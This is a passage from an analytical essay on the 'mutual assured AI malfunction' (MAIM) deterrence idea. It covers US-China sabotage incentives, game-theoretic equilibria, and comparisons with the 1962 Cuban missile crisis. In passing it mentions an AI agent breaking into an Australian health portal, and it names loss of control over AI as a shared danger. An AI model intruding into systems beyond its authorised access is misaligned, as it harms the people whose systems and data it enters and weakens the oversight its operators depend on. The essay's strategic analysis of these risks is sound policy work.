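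The saboteur would also have to worry about retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could encourage that fear by promising massive retaliation and by fortifying its data centres to make an attack less likely to succeed.

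If both governments behaved this way, they would be back in Schelling's contest of nerve. China would escalate to show how much it feared an American superintelligence, and the United States would threaten war to make China back down. The nuclear danger might keep them from fighting, but it would restrain China from sabotage at least as much as it would restrain the United States from developing superintelligence.

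Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state seeking total dominance has already committed something close to an act of war, so rivals who sabotage it are defending themselves. Opinion could move toward this view, since few people in 1930 would have accepted mutual assured destruction either. But most governments now regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an attack on a country. A president whose citizens had just died in such an attack would find it hard to accept that the other side was acting in self-defence.

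### Formal models and governments in 2026

Critics and modellers disagree about whether MAIM would settle into any stable pattern. *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a forum post, claims that it has no Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change alone. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds an equilibrium in which both sides sabotage each other.

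Root begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which sabotage is each state's best choice although both would be richer if neither attacked. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the competition worse. The result for repeated rounds is surprising because rivals who expect to meet again often find it easier to cooperate. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both sides, such as misuse of AI or loss of control.

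This agrees with the strategy games the MIRI essay describes, in which sabotage was common and restraint uncommon. The outcome depends heavily on the payoffs. If leaders thought the shared danger was small, Root's model would predict a long campaign of mutual sabotage.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to have adopted the reasoning behind MAIM. Mazarr finds that American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay there, while most Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which the spread of AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja think intelligence analysts in both countries already understand the stakes, which may be true, but analysts do not decide policy. Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but that is far less than a shared understanding of what would justify an attack.

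The more elaborate version of MAIM would also need inspections at a time when arms control is in decline. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. They suggest that AI rivals start with confidence-building measures, which would make each side's activities more open without limiting them.

### Whether sabotage would recreate the dangers of 1962

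In October 1962, the closest parallel to mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) was the air strike that Kennedy decided against. Its supporters wanted to destroy the missiles in Cuba before they were ready, which put pressure on everyone to decide quickly. A state that feared a rival's superintelligence would be under the same pressure, because it might be unable to attack once the system was finished.

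Sabotage could make this worse if the attacker loses little by it and can deny responsibility. Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival became dominant and 10 if it carried out a cyberattack, and the attack was certain to work. It should attack whenever it thinks the chance of a real bid for dominance is above 10 percent. In the earlier example, about 15 percent of alarms were real, so this government would act on every alarm and be wrong about 85 percent of the time. If it would lose 30 by attacking instead, it would wait for better evidence.

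Arnold's AI Frontiers essay describes how each side might expect the other to attack on suspicion of a breakthrough, and so decide to attack first. The 2025 RAND essay that Mazarr quotes warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace by making a first strike useless.

Governments could also misread each other. Kennedy's blockade was public and slow, so Khrushchev could see what it was. When a training run fails, its developers may not know whether a rival, a criminal or a software fault caused it. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese data centre during a confrontation, as one did into the Australian health portal, Beijing might reasonably take it for the start of an escalation, much as Khrushchev feared that a lost U-2 over Siberia could look like a bomber. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk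 of an AI Race* warns that an AI race would already make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Leaders would not control all the important decisions either. To be ready for sabotage, a state has to recruit agents and plant malicious software in its rival's systems long before it intends to use them, and the people who manage these operations could act early or make mistakes. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that military cyber units need little excuse to prepare attacks. The Soviet officers who shot down Major Anderson's U-2 belonged to a chain of command that led to Khrushchev, but a private company in the rival state might begin fully automated research before its own government understood what it was doing.

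One important difference in MAIM's favour is that a ruined training run kills nobody, and a government that has suffered one can take weeks to decide how to respond. Kennedy would have had much less time if B-59 had fired its nuclear torpedo. But because covert attacks are mild, states may carry out many of them. If each had only a 1 percent chance of leading to an armed clash, the chance of at least one clash from 50 attacks would be about 39 percent.

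Some RAND researchers would rather make sabotage pointless. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry hard to disrupt and preparing defences against whatever weapons a rival's AI might produce. Mazarr proposes something similar, and would add a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Both plans rest on an idea from nuclear history, that a state able to survive an attack has less reason to act in haste.

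The comparison is imperfect because a protected missile is useful mainly for retaliation, while a protected data centre also helps its owner win the race. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a race between hidden and fortified projects would cause panic. Mazarr is less worried because he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so no single moment would give one country the power to dominate the other. There is little reason to threaten sabotage if he is right, but if he is wrong, fortifying American data centres would protect them from attack while giving China more reason to strike before the work was complete.
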